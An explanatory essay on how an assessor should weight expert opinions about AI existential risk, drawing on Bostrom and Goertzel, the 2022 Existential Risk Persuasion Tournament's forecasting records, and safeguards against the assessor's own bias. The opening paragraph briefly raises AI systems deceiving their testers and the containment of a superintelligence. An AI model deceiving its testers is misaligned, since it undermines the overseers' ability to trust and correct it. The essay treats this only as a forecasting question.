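An assessor could use test questions to weight Bostrom's and Goertzel's opinions on some statements. Both men could forecast how often next year's AI systems will deceive testers, or how well those systems will predict people's moral judgements. Their answers would bear on containment and on giving an AI safe goals. It is much harder to think of a test question about whether a superintelligence would change its own values, and skill at forecasting deception might be irrelevant to that statement.

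An assessor's opinion can also influence which test questions they choose, and so whom they believe. Someone who expects rapid AI progress might choose questions about benchmarks, on which people with the same expectation have recently done well, while someone more sceptical might ask how quickly businesses will adopt new technology.

### What the tournament's track record shows

Cooke's method tests experts at the time of the assessment, whereas a track record comes from their earlier forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a US government-sponsored tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than others. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on existential risk forecasts comes only slowly, and that short-run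 events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to test whether track records could help anyway. From June to October, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

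Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This record supports giving tournament participants more weight than the public, but it gives no reason to prefer superforecasters to experts overall, or experts to superforecasters.

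The groups differed more clearly on AI progress. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
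| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these were four independent tests, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. An assessor who had trusted both groups equally would then give the experts 98% of the weight on questions about AI progress. But all four outcomes may reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than most people expected. In that case, the four outcomes together are about as informative as a single question, and the experts' weight should be between 68% and 79%.

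The climate forecasts are a further reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. They may simply have been more optimistic about the technologies they study, although the AI and climate specialists were different people.

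Track records can also change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2021 to 2023 experiment by Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. An assessor who had fixed each group's weight after the first year would have missed the researchers' improvement.

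The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Giving the most accurate people more weight would therefore barely change the average risk estimate.

That result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak relationship, and many were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued, so good forecasters had little chance to stand out. More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

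An assessor who wants a particular answer can find a measure of skill that supports it. The participants who best predicted what other participants would say gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that, of four forecasters and groups who had done especially well in a different contest, three had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that the comparison might reflect confirmation bias. Neither measure is obviously the right one for extinction, so choosing between them after seeing the risk estimates would again let the assessor's own opinion decide whom to believe.

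For now, equal weights are a better default than weights from this record. The median of participants' forecasts, which doesn't depend on anyone's past accuracy, was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but not clearly more accurate than a simple extension of the trend. A sensible compromise would be to weight experts by track record on statements similar to those in the record, such as how soon a system will pass a given test, and equally on the rest.

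### Keeping the assessor's opinion visible

The simplest safeguard is to fix the weights before seeing the experts' answers. The assessor writes down each expert's weight for each statement, with the reason, and has somebody else keep a dated copy. This follows Christensen's and Elga's advice, because a reason written in advance can't depend on whether the expert agrees with the assessor. The assessor can also list what would justify changing a weight later, such as learning that an expert misread the question.

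It is difficult to weight famous experts without knowing their views. Anybody qualified to assess Bostrom and Goertzel in 2017 would already have known roughly what they thought. A partial solution is to ask several people from different camps to set the weights separately, then publish each set. If they all favour Goertzel on containment, readers can be more confident that the weighting doesn't just reflect one assessor's opinion.

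The experts should also have the chance to correct any imputed numbers. Baum and colleagues thank Goertzel, but not Bostrom, for comments on a draft, and they don't say whether Goertzel agreed with the values they assigned to him. If only one side checks its numbers, mistakes about the other side are more likely to go uncorrected. The assessor should ask each expert for a number before showing them the imputed one, since a person who sees 0.9 may be reluctant to answer 0.5. If an expert doesn't reply, the assessor can use a range. For example, a range of 0.7 to 0.95 for Bostrom's second value would put his total between 0.40 and 0.54.

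Publishing results under several weightings helps only if the assessor chooses the weightings well. Baum and colleagues reported results under their own weights, under equal weights, and with all the weight on one expert or the other. These results covered the full range from 0.10 to 0.51, but they could not show that 0.25 and 0.26 were close by coincidence. Changing one weight at a time would have shown this. The assessor should also publish one result that includes their opinion of the arguments and one that leaves it out.

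Weighting experts' forecasts cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%, so any weighted average of the two would have been below 25%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might also be wrong about the long-run risks.

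The 2017 weights had to add up to 1 for each statement, which left no room for any position except Bostrom's and Goertzel's. As a result, the model could never give a risk above 0.51. Roman Yampolskiy, one of its three authors, has since put his p(doom) at 99% or more. He may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted the numbers only as an illustration.

An assessor can allow for this by reserving some weight for the possibility that neither expert is right. Suppose that possibility gets a weight of 0.2, and the model's result of 0.25 gets the other 0.8. The risk if both men are wrong could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall risk is between 0.20 and 0.40. Reserving 0.5 would widen the range to between 0.13 and 0.63. The assessor could narrow the range by asking people who reject both men's positions for their own estimates.
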